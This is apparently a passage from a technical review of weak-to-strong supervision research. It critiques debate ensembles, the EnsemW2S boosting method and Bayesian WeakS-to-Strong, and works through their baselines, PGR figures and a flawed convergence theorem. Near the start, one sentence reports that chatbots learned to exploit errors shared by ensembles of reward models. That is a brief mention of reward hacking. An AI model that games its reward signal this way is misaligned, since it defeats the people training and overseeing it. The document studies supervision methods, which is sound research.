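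Work on other tasks suggests the same. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) examines 15 models that predict brain activity and differ only in their seed. Fine-tuning changed their weights in almost unrelated directions, but the models made nearly the same predictions, and combining them gained almost nothing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger benefit from varying the seed when it combined reward models in groups of five. Groups that differed only in the fine-tuning seed beat single models, and groups that differed in the pretraining seed did better still. But even the models in this second kind of group shared some errors, which the chatbots trained with them learned to exploit.

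The finetune ensemble is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that the debates have to go to different supervisors. The debate ensemble also had more information, with four debates per question instead of one. A single supervisor could label each question four times, reading a different debate each time, and average the answers. This would need one fine-tuned supervisor instead of four, and it might work just as well. Sang and colleagues did something similar with sampled background knowledge, and it barely helped their student. Lang and colleagues did not try it with debates.

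The extra debates also take a lot of compute. With 20,000 examples and three turns per debate, a finetune ensemble needs 60,000 arguments from the strong model, and a debate ensemble of four needs 240,000. Lang and colleagues tried debate ensembles of three to six members on SciQ and AnthropicHH. They report a clear improvement from three to four members and almost none after that. The benefit of averaging normally shrinks smoothly as an ensemble grows, so the jump from three to four may be partly noise.

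### Help from the strong model

The debate ensemble's advantage over a single supervisor without debates combines the benefit of having several supervisors with the benefit of help from the strong model. Lang and colleagues did not train an ensemble of four supervisors that read no debates, which would be needed to separate the two. The debaters and the student are also copies of the same pretrained model, so some of what the student learned from the labels may have been its own knowledge, passed back through the supervisors. That is legitimate if the aim is to bring out what the student already knows, but the experiment differs from one in which the supervisors work alone.

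Lang and colleagues tried two kinds of one-sided help, and neither worked. In consultancy, one copy of Qwen-14B argues for a randomly chosen answer. In market-making, it argues against the answer that the small model chose. On the three usable datasets, the resulting students scored between 0.4 points below and 0.1 points above students whose supervisor had read nothing. Debate did better, but the comparison used the full debate ensemble of four supervisors, and Lang and colleagues do not say whether consultancy and market-making also had four. The student of a single supervisor that had read a debate scored only 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the consultancy and market-making students.

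More recent work suggests that whether debate helps depends on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that on code and logic problems, debate beat the baselines only when the judge was capable enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics for weaker models to judge. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this drop was not quite statistically significant.

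Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the ways they combined AI judges improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges. This fits the weak result for the finetune ensemble, in which several models also judged the same debate. But Carro and colleagues did not fine-tune their judges or train a student on the judges' answers, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

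### Which tests the student passed

Lang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the supervisors that read debates, either individually or combined, so readers can't check whether the student beat the ensemble or its best member. PGR doesn't show this either, because its baseline is a supervisor that never read a debate. On SciQ, that supervisor scored 90.0%, and the student trained on the debate ensemble's labels scored 92.6%. If the ensemble itself scored 92%, the student's PGR against it would be 0.43 instead of 0.76. If the ensemble scored 93%, the student was less accurate than the labels it trained on.

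The student did not reach the strong ceiling on any dataset. On the three usable ones it fell short by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

Students taught by the debate ensemble beat those taught by a single debate-reading supervisor by 0.9 points on SciQ, 0.5 on BoolQ and 0.4 on CosmosQA. This is the closest the results come to a comparison with a student taught by the best supervisor alone. The single supervisor was not necessarily the best of the four, but all four were the same model with the same training, so the best was probably only slightly better than the others. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a clearly weaker supervisor would be worth including if it had read a different debate.

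## EnsemW2S: boosting language models token by token

The boosted supervisors in the GPT-2 experiments only had to answer yes or no. A language model normally writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary AdaBoost can't handle this because answers vary in length and each token is a choice among thousands of candidates. *EnsemW2S* (final version 2026), by Aakriti Agrawal and colleagues, adapts boosting to written answers by treating every token of every answer as a training example with its own weight. Each new supervisor's training then concentrates on the tokens that the previous ones got wrong.

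### Training the experts

Agrawal and colleagues call the supervisors experts. All of them start as copies of one small pretrained model, and all learn from the same questions with true answers. If the answers contain $n$ tokens in total, training works like this:

1. Give every answer token the same weight, $1/n$.
2. Measure $p$, the share of these tokens that the pretrained model predicts wrongly before any fine-tuning.
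3. Draw $n$ tokens at random with replacement, so that heavier tokens come up more often. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them.
4. Add up the weights of the tokens that this new expert gets wrong. This is its error, $e$. If $e$ is not below $p$, stop.
5. Give the expert a voting weight, $\alpha$.
6. Multiply the weight of each token it got wrong by $\exp(\alpha)$, and rescale all the token weights so that they sum to 1.
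7. Repeat from step 3.

Step 3 puts the drawn tokens back into their sentences, because training on thousands of isolated tokens would be slow. The expert takes the whole sentence as input, but only the drawn tokens count towards its loss. If the answer is "the ball rolls farther on ice" and the draw includes "farther" and "ice", the expert is trained to predict only those two words. In the first round, all weights are equal, so the draw is an ordinary bootstrap sample.

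The expert's voting weight is

$$\alpha = \ln\frac{1-e}{e} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term is the log-odds that AdaBoost also uses. The second changes how accurate an expert must be to join the ensemble. AdaBoost requires each expert to be right more than half the time, which a small model may not manage when it has to pick the exact next token. The new formula instead requires an expert to be more accurate than the pretrained model, and one that only matches it gets a weight of zero. This requirement is easier to meet than AdaBoost's if the pretrained model is wrong on more than half the tokens, and harder if it is wrong on fewer.

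The usual extension of AdaBoost to $c$ classes instead adds $\ln(c-1)$ to each expert's weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this term would be 10.8 and would make all the weights nearly equal.

Suppose the pretrained model is wrong on 40% of tokens, and two experts have errors of 0.30 and 0.35. The second term is $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, so the experts get weights of 0.44 and 0.21, and the better one has about twice as much influence. If the second term were $\ln(c-1)$ instead, their weights would be nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4.

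The same weight controls how far the next expert's training data shifts. In the example, the tokens the first expert got wrong become 1.56 times as heavy, which raises their share of the total weight from 30% to 40%. The update always raises the previous expert's error to $p$, whereas AdaBoost raises it to 50%. A new expert that repeated the previous expert's predictions would therefore fail the test in step 4.

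### Writing the labels

To label a new question, every expert reads the question and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The algorithm averages these probabilities using the experts' weights, samples a token from the result, adds it to the answer and repeats. Suppose the next word is "more" or "less", and the two experts above assign probabilities of 0.40 and 0.90 to "more". The weighted average is 0.56, so "more" is the likelier word, although the expert with the larger weight assigned a higher probability to "less".

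All the main experiments use multiple-choice questions, so the algorithm then compares the written answer with the options and uses the closest one as the weak label.

Agrawal and colleagues found that averaging the models' raw scores instead of their probabilities did not help, and that giving each whole answer one weight worked less well than weighting tokens. Labelling takes a lot of compute because every expert has to run for every token, which is partly why they chose datasets with short answers.

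### Results with Qwen models

In the main experiment, the experts are Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, and the student is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. An ensemble has at most five experts, and a validation set with true labels determines how many. The questions come from ARC (school science), Quartz (how one quantity affects another) and Math-mc (mathematics).

Agrawal and colleagues split the data in two ways. In the random split, the experts learn from one half of a dataset and label the other half. In the easy-to-hard split, they learn from easy questions and label hard ones. In a third test, models trained on Math-mc answer mathematics questions at three levels of difficulty from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

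All figures are accuracies in per cent. The last column is for a student trained only on the experts' true labels.

| Test | One expert | Ensemble | Student of one expert | Student of ensemble | Strong ceiling | Student, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 | 56.04 |
| Quartz, random | 81.25 | 85.20 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 | 83.47 |
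| Math-mc, random | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 | 62.90 |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.00 | 45.76 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 | 45.42 |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 80.99 | 82.02 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 | 82.48 |
| Math-mc, easy to hard | – | – | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 | 49.00 |
| MMLU, elementary | 71.43 | 73.28 | 73.91 | 76.19 | 75.66 | 73.57 |
| MMLU, high school | 50.00 | 53.00 | 52.59 | 53.70 | 54.00 | 52.18 |
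| MMLU, college | 33.00 | 37.00 | 46.00 | 47.00 | 47.50 | 44.00 |

Two cells are blank because the published figures look like a copying error. They repeat the 33% and 37% from the college row, and another table in *EnsemW2S* lists the same single expert at 50.16%.

On the random split of Quartz, boosting raised the supervisor's accuracy by 3.95 points and the student's by 3.15. The ensemble's student beat the ensemble and came within 0.7 points of the ceiling. Its PGR is 0.91 with the single expert as the weak baseline and 0.81 with the ensemble as the baseline.

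The student's lead over its teacher shrank from 3.70 points with one expert to 2.90 with the ensemble, so the student improved because its teacher was better, not because it surpassed its teacher by more. The lead also shrank in five of the other seven rows where the expert scores are usable. The exceptions are the hard Quartz questions, where it grew from 2.30 to 3.69 points, and elementary mathematics. Bagging GPT-2 medium similarly improved the supervisors more than the students.

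The student trained by the ensemble did better than the one trained by the single expert in all nine rows, but some of the differences are tiny. In elementary mathematics it passed the ceiling by two questions out of 378, and the one-point gain in college mathematics amounts to a single question. The Quartz result is more reliable because the difference is about 25 correct answers out of 784, although the Qwen table has no error bars or repeated runs.

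It is unclear how much the experts' weights contributed. In the equal-weight votes described earlier, five experts scored 76.02% on the random split of Quartz, 9.2 points below the boosted ensemble. But the equal-weight ensemble always had five members, while the boosted one could stop earlier if fewer experts did better on the validation set. Some of the 9.2 points may therefore come from leaving out bad experts. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the number of experts in each Qwen ensemble or their weights, which would settle the question.

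### The student also saw true labels

The Qwen student also trains on the experts' data with the true labels, unlike the student in the original experiment by Burns and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues call this sensible because people would have those labels anyway, but it changes what the results mean.

On the random split of Quartz, a student that trained on those true labels alone scored 83.47%. It beat the single expert by 2.2 points without any weak supervision, because it was a larger model trained on the same data. Students trained this way beat the single expert in every row with usable expert scores. Beating a single expert in this table is therefore not evidence that a student learned to overcome the expert's mistakes.

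The accuracy gained from the weak labels is a more informative measure. The two halves of a random split are interchangeable, so a student trained on true labels for either half alone should score about 83.5% on Quartz. The ceiling of 88.78% must then come from true labels for both halves, so true labels for the second half add about 5.3 points. The single expert's labels for that half added 1.5 points, or 28% of the possible gain, and the ensemble's labels added 4.6 points, or 87%.

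| Random split | Gain from one expert's labels | Gain from ensemble's labels | Gain from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.70 | 2.66 | 3.35 |
| Quartz | 1.48 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Math-mc | 0.00 | 2.10 | 2.97 |

By this measure, the case for the ensemble is stronger than the PGR figures suggest. One expert's labels barely helped a student that already had true labels, while the ensemble's labels helped 71% to 87% as much as true labels did. The effect is surprisingly large for an ensemble only two to four points more accurate than one expert, so it would be good to see it repeated. On the hard ARC questions, the ensemble's labels recovered only 22% of the possible gain.

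The student trained on true labels was also a better labeller than the single expert. It could have labelled the second half of the data itself, or Agrawal and colleagues could have boosted several copies of the 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone who can fine-tune the strong model on true labels could do either. They tried neither, so it isn't clear that the student needed weak supervisors.

EnsemW2S motivates its method with the example of people who specialise in different fields, but its experts are copies of one model trained on different samples of the same answers, so they have no specialties. The experiment therefore tests whether boosting can correct some of one supervisor's mistakes. We can't learn from it how to combine supervisors with different knowledge or clearly different strengths.

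### The method across model sizes

Agrawal and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of models from the older Pythia family, with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The students in these pairs trained only on weak labels, and the results are averages over three runs. The table shows results on the random split of Quartz for the six pairs whose experts were clearly better than guessing.

| Experts and student | One expert | Ensemble | Student of one expert | Student of ensemble | Strong ceiling |
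|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, 1B | 59.3 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 63.4 |
| 410M, 1.4B | 59.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 68.8 |
| 410M, 2.8B | 58.3 | 59.2 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 73.4 |
| 1B, 1.4B | 62.0 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| 1B, 2.8B | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| 1.4B, 2.8B | 69.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 73.8 |

The ensemble's student beat the single expert's student in all 15 pairs, by 1.4 points on average. But without true labels, students rarely surpassed their teachers. In the six pairs above, no single expert's student matched its teacher, and only one ensemble's student beat its teacher.

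The other nine pairs had experts with 70 or 160 million parameters. Quartz questions have two options, and these experts scored about 50%, so they were guessing. Their students reached 51% to 53%, even when the same student could have reached 73% with true labels. Boosting can't help experts that have learned nothing useful about the task, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the models are too small to learn.

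The ARC results are even less informative. ARC questions usually have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. On the easy-to-hard split, every student scored below that, and the ceilings were only 19% to 27%. Agrawal and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by how badly Pythia-160M did on it, so the hard questions were ones that this family of models tends to get wrong.

#### Better tokens, but not better labels

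The gains on Quartz are puzzling because the labels did not improve. On the questions that the experts labelled for the student, the ensembles were more accurate than a single expert in seven pairs and less accurate in eight, with an average difference of almost zero. On the easy-to-hard split, the ensembles' labels were 0.8 points less accurate on average, but their students were 0.8 points more accurate.

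Boosting did raise the share of correct tokens, as it was designed to, in all 15 pairs on both splits, in one case from 18% to 26%. But many tokens in an answer don't help to distinguish the right option from the wrong one. If the options are "the ball will roll farther" and "the ball will roll less far", an expert can become much better at predicting "the ball will roll" without getting any better at answering the question.

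The students may have gained because the ensembles' mistakes were harder to learn than a single expert's, or because the experimenters picked the best results. The final version of *EnsemW2S* says that a validation set determined the number of experts. But the first version, from 2024, contains the same Pythia figures, and its charts show the round that produced the best student, as they do for GPT-2. The numbers of experts fit the first version's account, since a choice based on the experts' own accuracy would not depend on the student. With 70-million-parameter experts, the ensemble has three members for the smallest student, five for the 1-billion-parameter student and two for the largest.

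Even if the four possible ensembles of two to five members were equally good, the best of their four students would score about one standard error above the average by chance. Here that is about half a point, or a third of the average gain on the random split. Selection could therefore explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

The Pythia experts' weights are also odd. Nearly all of them lie between 9 and 11, but the formula would give an expert with an error of 0.30 a weight of 10 only if the pretrained model were wrong on 99.99% of tokens. The last expert's weight is usually within a few per cent of the first's. For the 1.4-billion-parameter experts on the random split of Quartz, for example, the two weights are 9.87 and 9.65. Most of these ensembles were therefore close to plain averages, which the new formula was supposed to prevent.

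### The convergence theorem

*EnsemW2S* includes a theorem about the ensemble's error on its training tokens. If every expert's error $e_t$ is below $p$, then this error is at most the product of one factor per expert, which simplifies to

$$Z_t = \left(\frac{e_t}{p}\right)^{p}\left(\frac{1-e_t}{1-p}\right)^{1-p}.$$

Each factor is below 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially if the experts stay better than the pretrained model by a fixed amount. The 2025 preprint of *EnsemW2S* used the factor $(1-e_t)/(1-p)$ instead, which is above 1 whenever the expert beats the pretrained model, so the bound would have grown with every expert. The final version adds a corrected proof in an appendix.

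The main text assumes that tokens are independent, which is false for language, since "York" is much more likely after "New" than elsewhere. The corrected proof holds without this assumption because it is algebra about a fixed list of tokens, which can contain any pattern. Independence matters only for predicting how the ensemble will do on new text. For that, the final version gives a second argument, which allows each token to depend on the earlier ones and bounds the average chance of error on the next token.

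The theorem has more serious problems than independence, one of which is that its bound is very loose. In the earlier example, with $p$ at 0.40 and errors of 0.30 and 0.35, the factors are 0.978 and 0.995. After two experts, the theorem guarantees only that the ensemble is wrong on at most 97% of its training tokens. If every expert had an error of 0.30, it would take 54 experts to bring the bound below the 30% error of the first expert alone, and the experiments used at most five.

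The corrected proof also has a gap when $p$ is above one half. It defines each token's margin as the vote for the correct token minus $(1-p)/p$ times the total vote for all other tokens, and it assumes that this margin is never positive when the ensemble is wrong. Suppose $p$ is 0.8, so that the factor is 1/4. If the correct token gets 40% of the vote and one wrong token gets 60%, the ensemble is wrong, but the margin is $0.4 - 0.6/4 = 0.25$.

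A small example shows that the theorem can fail in this case. Suppose half the training tokens are "more" and half are "less", and each expert either always predicts "more" or always predicts "less". Whatever the token weights, one of these two predictions is wrong on at most half the total weight, so there is always an expert with an error well below 0.8. The bound therefore falls towards zero as experts are added, but the ensemble predicts the same word every time, so it is wrong on half the tokens. Small models are the most likely to have a $p$ above one half. Even after fine-tuning, the 70-million-parameter Pythia expert got 82% of the Quartz test tokens wrong.

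Finally, the theorem describes an easier task than labelling. It assumes that the experts predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, whereas during labelling they predict it from the ensemble's own output, including its mistakes. If the ensemble picks the right token 95% of the time when all the earlier tokens are correct, it will write a ten-token answer without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The theorem also covers only the questions and true answers that the experts trained on, but the labels that matter are for new questions.

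## WeakS-to-Strong: five small language models supervising one larger model

The ensembles so far consisted of copies of one pretrained model. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used five small models from different families, which different developers had pretrained separately. The capital S in "WeakS" marks the plural. The researchers wanted the supervisors to imitate a group of people with varying opinions, and they compared three ways of passing the supervisors' labels to a student.

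The supervisors were GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters), OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama (1.1 billion). They worked on two main tasks:

- **SciQ**, in the same yes-or-no format as in the GPT-2 experiments. The supervisors trained on 5,000 examples with true labels and labelled another 5,000 for the student, Qwen-7B. The test set had 1,000 examples.
- **Slot filling**, which means extracting details from a spoken command to a home assistant. Given a request for a reminder about a business meeting at 3 and 45 pm, the model should write "3 and 45 pm" as the time. The supervisors and the student, Llama-2-7B, each had 2,000 commands to train on.

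On SciQ, the supervisors' accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. The supervisors differ much more in origin than in strength, so this experiment also provides little evidence about mixing clearly weaker supervisors with stronger ones.

### Averaging the losses

The simplest method computes the student's loss against each supervisor's label separately and takes a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y_i\big)$$

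Here $y_i$ is the label from supervisor $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose three supervisors with equal weights give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the weighted sum of the three losses equals the loss against a single soft label of 0.6. On a classification task, averaging the losses is therefore the same as averaging the labels, which is what Lang and colleagues did with their debate ensembles.

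In slot filling, the supervisors write answers of different lengths, which can't be averaged this way. The student instead trains on every supervisor's answer, with each answer's loss divided by its length.

Cui and colleagues chose the weights before training instead of deriving them from the data, so Li and Cai list the method among those with hand-set or heuristic weights. On SciQ, all the weights were equal.

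### Joint decoding

The second method, which applies only to written answers, has the supervisors agree on one answer before the student sees it:

1. Each supervisor writes its five most probable answers to the question.
2. Every supervisor scores every answer in the pool by how probable it finds it, including the answers that other supervisors wrote.
3. The method takes a weighted sum of the scores for each answer, and the answer with the highest sum becomes the label.

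With five supervisors, the pool has 25 answers. A bad answer from one supervisor should rarely be chosen, because the others must also assign it a high probability. If the student instead trains on every supervisor's answer, it also trains on the bad ones.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

The third method, the Bayesian one, adapts a technique from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). The student outputs a positive number for each class, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, rather than a probability. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The student's prediction for class $k$ is the mean, $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the total of the $K$ numbers. The larger the total, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around that mean, so the total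 acts as a measure of evidence, and *probly* (2026) uses $K/\alpha_0$ to measure how much evidence is missing.

With two classes, outputs of (4, 1) and (40, 10) both give "yes" a probability of 80%, but by this measure the uncertainty from missing evidence is 40% for the first and 4% for the second.

If a supervisor's label is class $k$, the main part of the student's loss is

$$L_k = \ln \alpha_0 - \ln \alpha_k.$$

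For the label "yes", this is $\ln 5 - \ln 4 = 0.22$ for the first output and $\ln 50 - \ln 40 = 0.22$ for the second. Both equal $-\ln 0.8$, the ordinary cross-entropy of an 80% prediction. This part of the loss is the same as a normal classifier's, and it doesn't depend on the amount of evidence if the predicted probability stays the same.

The difference comes from a second term, the regulariser. It sets the labelled class's $\alpha$ to 1 and penalises whatever evidence remains for the other classes. With two classes and the label "no", the penalty is

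$$R_{\text{no}} = \ln \alpha_{\text{yes}} - \frac{\alpha_{\text{yes}}-1}{\alpha_{\text{yes}}},$$

which is 0.64 when $\alpha_{\text{yes}}$ is 4 and 2.71 when it is 40. A prediction that contradicts the label becomes more costly the more evidence the student attaches to it. Cui and colleagues weight both terms by the supervisors' probabilities $p_k^{(i)}$:

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(i)}\big(L_k + \lambda R_k\big)$$

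In the earlier example, the three supervisors gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 1 and every $\alpha$ must be at least 1, the loss without the regulariser is lowest when the student predicts "yes" with a probability of 0.60. With the regulariser, the best output is (1.18, 1), a prediction of 0.54. If the supervisors instead averaged 0.95, the best output would be (9.55, 1), a prediction of 0.91. The regulariser moves both predictions towards 0.5 and leaves the student with much less evidence on the example where the supervisors disagree. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) likewise notes that this term can change a model's class probabilities as well as its evidence.

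The Bayesian loss is linear in the supervisors' probabilities, so it depends only on their weighted average. With equal weights, three supervisors that all give 0.6 produce the same loss as three that give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The student therefore can't learn from this loss whether the supervisors disagreed on an example or were all unsure about it. This conflicts with Cui and colleagues' stated aim of estimating the whole distribution of human opinion from a few annotators. In effect, the method averages the labels and then trains the student on that average with a different loss.

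As before, the confidence loss uses the student's own hard prediction as an additional label. The Bayesian version applies the Bayesian loss to this label too.

### Results on SciQ

The figures below are accuracies in per cent. Cui and colleagues trained each student three times with different random seeds, and the ± values are standard deviations across the three runs. The strong ceiling is 89.8%. FlyingSquid is a label model, which estimates each supervisor's reliability from the agreement among the supervisors.

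| Source of the student's labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.7 | 80.8 ± 0.7 | 82.8 ± 0.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9 | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 1.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 79.3 ± 0.9 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 72.9 | 82.3 ± 1.5 | 84.3 ± 0.8 |
| TinyLlama | 73.1 | 83.2 ± 0.4 | 83.8 ± 0.5 |
| First three, averaging | – | 81.6 ± 0.2 | 83.1 ± 1.3 |
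| First three, FlyingSquid | – | 80.9 ± 0.5 | 82.5 ± 0.3 |
| First three, Bayesian | – | 81.9 ± 0.6 | 85.0 ± 0.6 |
| All five, averaging | – | 83.2 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 0.6 |
| All five, FlyingSquid | – | 83.2 ± 0.4 | 85.5 ± 0.7 |
| All five, Bayesian | – | 83.1 ± 0.8 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |

Every student, including the one trained only on Pythia's labels, beat every supervisor. Beating the best supervisor is an easy test here because labels from a single supervisor already brought Qwen-7B most of the way to its ceiling performance.

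A student taught by one supervisor is a harder baseline to beat. With three supervisors (OPT-1.3B, GPT-2 Large and Pythia) and the confidence loss, averaging reached 83.1%, a point below the student taught by OPT alone, although OPT was not the most accurate of the three. The Bayesian method reached 85.0%. With all five supervisors, averaging reached 85.3%, FlyingSquid 85.5% and the Bayesian method 86.6%, against 84.3% for the best single-supervisor student. The Bayesian method's lead of 2.3 points is 23 test questions. If anything, this lead slightly understates the benefit, because the best single-supervisor student was picked from five by test score.

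Cui and colleagues do not report how accurate the combined labels were, so the table can't directly show whether the student improved on them, but it almost certainly did. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five supervisors this accurate would be right about 85% of the time. The supervisors agree with one another on about 75% of the examples, which is more than independent errors would produce, so the actual vote must have been less accurate.

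#### The loss or the supervisors?

Without the confidence loss, the Bayesian method did no better than averaging, with scores within 0.3 points of each other for three supervisors and within 0.1 for five. The formulas suggest this is because, in the two-class case, the regulariser moves the ideal prediction closer to one half but keeps it on the same side as the averaged label, so the student's answers shouldn't change. Adding the confidence loss raised the Bayesian students' scores by 3.1 and 3.5 points, and the averaging students' scores by only 1.5 and 2.1.

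The pattern was the same on CosmosQA, the reading-comprehension dataset. The first three supervisors scored between 64.2% and 65.4%, and the ceiling was 84.7%. With plain training, averaging reached 69.1% and the Bayesian method 69.4%. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method reached 76.0%, compared with 73.1% for the best single-supervisor student and 70.6% for FlyingSquid.

The benefit of the Bayesian method thus seems to come from how its loss interacts with the student's own predictions. Cui and colleagues suggest that the method uses those predictions more effectively in training, but they did not test the regulariser separately, so the mechanism is unclear. For example, a less confident student might be slower to reinforce its early mistakes.

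The Bayesian loss can be used with a single supervisor, but the results include no student trained that way. The Bayesian student's lead over the single-supervisor students therefore combines the effect of the extra supervisors with that of a different loss. Averaging is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same loss as the single-supervisor students. With averaging, the student with three supervisors scored 1.0 point lower than the best single-supervisor student, and the student with five scored 1.0 point higher. With plain training, even five supervisors only matched TinyLlama alone, at 83.2%.

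Differences of a point are also not very stable. In the 2024 version of the work, Cui and colleagues gave a single result for each method. Averaging over three supervisors scored 84.4% with the confidence loss, ahead of the best single-supervisor student at 83.2%. The published version averages three runs and finds the reverse order, though some settings may have changed between the versions. The spread across the three seeds probably reflects only variation in training the student, not in retraining the supervisors or drawing a new test set, because the published version gives a single accuracy for each supervisor.

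### Three different baselines for PGR

Cui and colleagues report that on SciQ, the student trained with five supervisors and the Bayesian method reached an average PGR of 0.828, 16% higher than the best single-supervisor student. The 0.828 is the average of five PGRs, each calculated with a different supervisor as the baseline. The single-supervisor figure, 0.714, is for the student supervised by OPT and uses only OPT's score of 69.9% as the baseline.

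The table recalculates PGR for the students trained with the confidence loss, using the most accurate supervisor (TinyLlama, 73.1%) as the baseline throughout.

| Student of | Accuracy | Reported PGR | Reported baseline | PGR against the best supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 0.71 | OPT-1.3B | 0.66 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 84.3 | 0.68 | BLOOM-1B1 | 0.67 |
| All five, averaging | 85.3 | 0.75 | Each in turn | 0.73 |
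| All five, FlyingSquid | 85.5 | 0.77 | Each in turn | 0.74 |
| All five, Bayesian | 86.6 | 0.83 | Each in turn | 0.81 |

On a common baseline, the Bayesian student's PGR falls slightly, to 0.81, and its relative lead over the best single-supervisor student is about 20%, so the mismatched baselines did not exaggerate its advantage. But they led to a comparison with the wrong student. BLOOM's student was slightly more accurate than OPT's, and its reported PGR was lower only because BLOOM was the better supervisor.

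The best single-supervisor student scored 5.5 points below the ceiling. The Bayesian method with five supervisors closed 42% of this gap, and averaging closed 18%.

### Why going from three to five does not isolate diversity

When Cui and colleagues added BLOOM and TinyLlama to the first three supervisors, averaging improved by 2.2 points and the Bayesian method by 1.6, both with the confidence loss. The student would probably have improved even if the two new supervisors had added no diversity, because they were the most accurate of the five on SciQ. Adding them raised the supervisors' mean accuracy from 70.0% to 71.2% and the best supervisor's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.1%. A student trained on either new model's labels alone did better than one trained by averaging the first three.

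A better test would hold accuracy fixed. One could compare all five supervisors with the three most accurate, or replace the two added supervisors with retrained copies of those already in the set. Cui and colleagues tried neither, but their slot-filling task comes closer to holding accuracy fixed. BLOOM was the least accurate supervisor on that task and TinyLlama the second most accurate, so adding them barely changed the mean accuracy.

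### Results on slot filling

Slot filling has its own metric, SLU-F1, which gives partial credit for nearly right answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the ceiling is 74.8.

| Source of the student's labels | Supervisor's score | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 66.0 | 68.7 ± 1.1 | 67.3 ± 1.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 66.5 | 66.0 ± 5.9 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |
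| Pythia-1.4B | 68.0 | 70.2 ± 0.7 | 69.1 ± 2.2 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 65.1 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 68.4 ± 2.1 |
| TinyLlama | 67.6 | 66.7 ± 0.6 | 65.8 ± 1.6 |
| First three, averaging | – | 71.1 ± 0.8 | 69.4 ± 1.3 |
| First three, joint decoding | – | 70.3 ± 0.3 | 70.4 ± 1.5 |
| First three, Bayesian | – | 71.2 ± 1.4 | 71.4 ± 1.4 |
| All five, averaging | – | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 69.4 ± 1.2 |
| All five, joint decoding | – | 67.1 ± 1.0 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
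| All five, Bayesian | – | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 72.1 ± 1.3 |

The five-supervisor Bayesian student reached 72.1, compared with 68.0 for the best supervisor and 70.2 for the best single-supervisor student. The best version of averaging, which used plain training, reached 71.6, and the half-point difference from the Bayesian method is well within the spread between seeds. Combining supervisors helped on this task even without the confidence loss, which lowered the averaging students' scores.

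Using five supervisors instead of three added between 0 and 0.7 points for averaging and the Bayesian method, which is also within the spread. The extra models made little difference when they did not raise the average quality of the supervisors.

PGR again depends on the baseline. Cui and colleagues report an average PGR of 0.668 for the Bayesian method and compare it with 0.399, which they give as the highest PGR of any single-supervisor student. That student, supervised by BLOOM, scored 69.0. The student supervised by Pythia scored higher, at 70.2, but had a PGR of only 0.320 because Pythia was a better supervisor than BLOOM. Measured against the best supervisor, the Bayesian student's PGR is 0.60.

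Even that figure depends on an uncertain ceiling. The 2024 version reported a ceiling of 78.1 for the same student model and listed the same scores for its three supervisors. With that ceiling, the Bayesian student would have a PGR of 0.41.

#### Soft labels for written answers

A yes-or-no supervisor produces a soft label automatically, but soft labels are harder to produce for written answers. The student and its supervisors divide words into tokens differently, so a supervisor's token probabilities don't correspond to the student's tokens. Cui and colleagues multiply a supervisor's token probabilities within each word to get a score for that word, then divide the score among the student's tokens for the same word. At each position, they distribute the remaining probability among the other tokens according to the student's own predictions.

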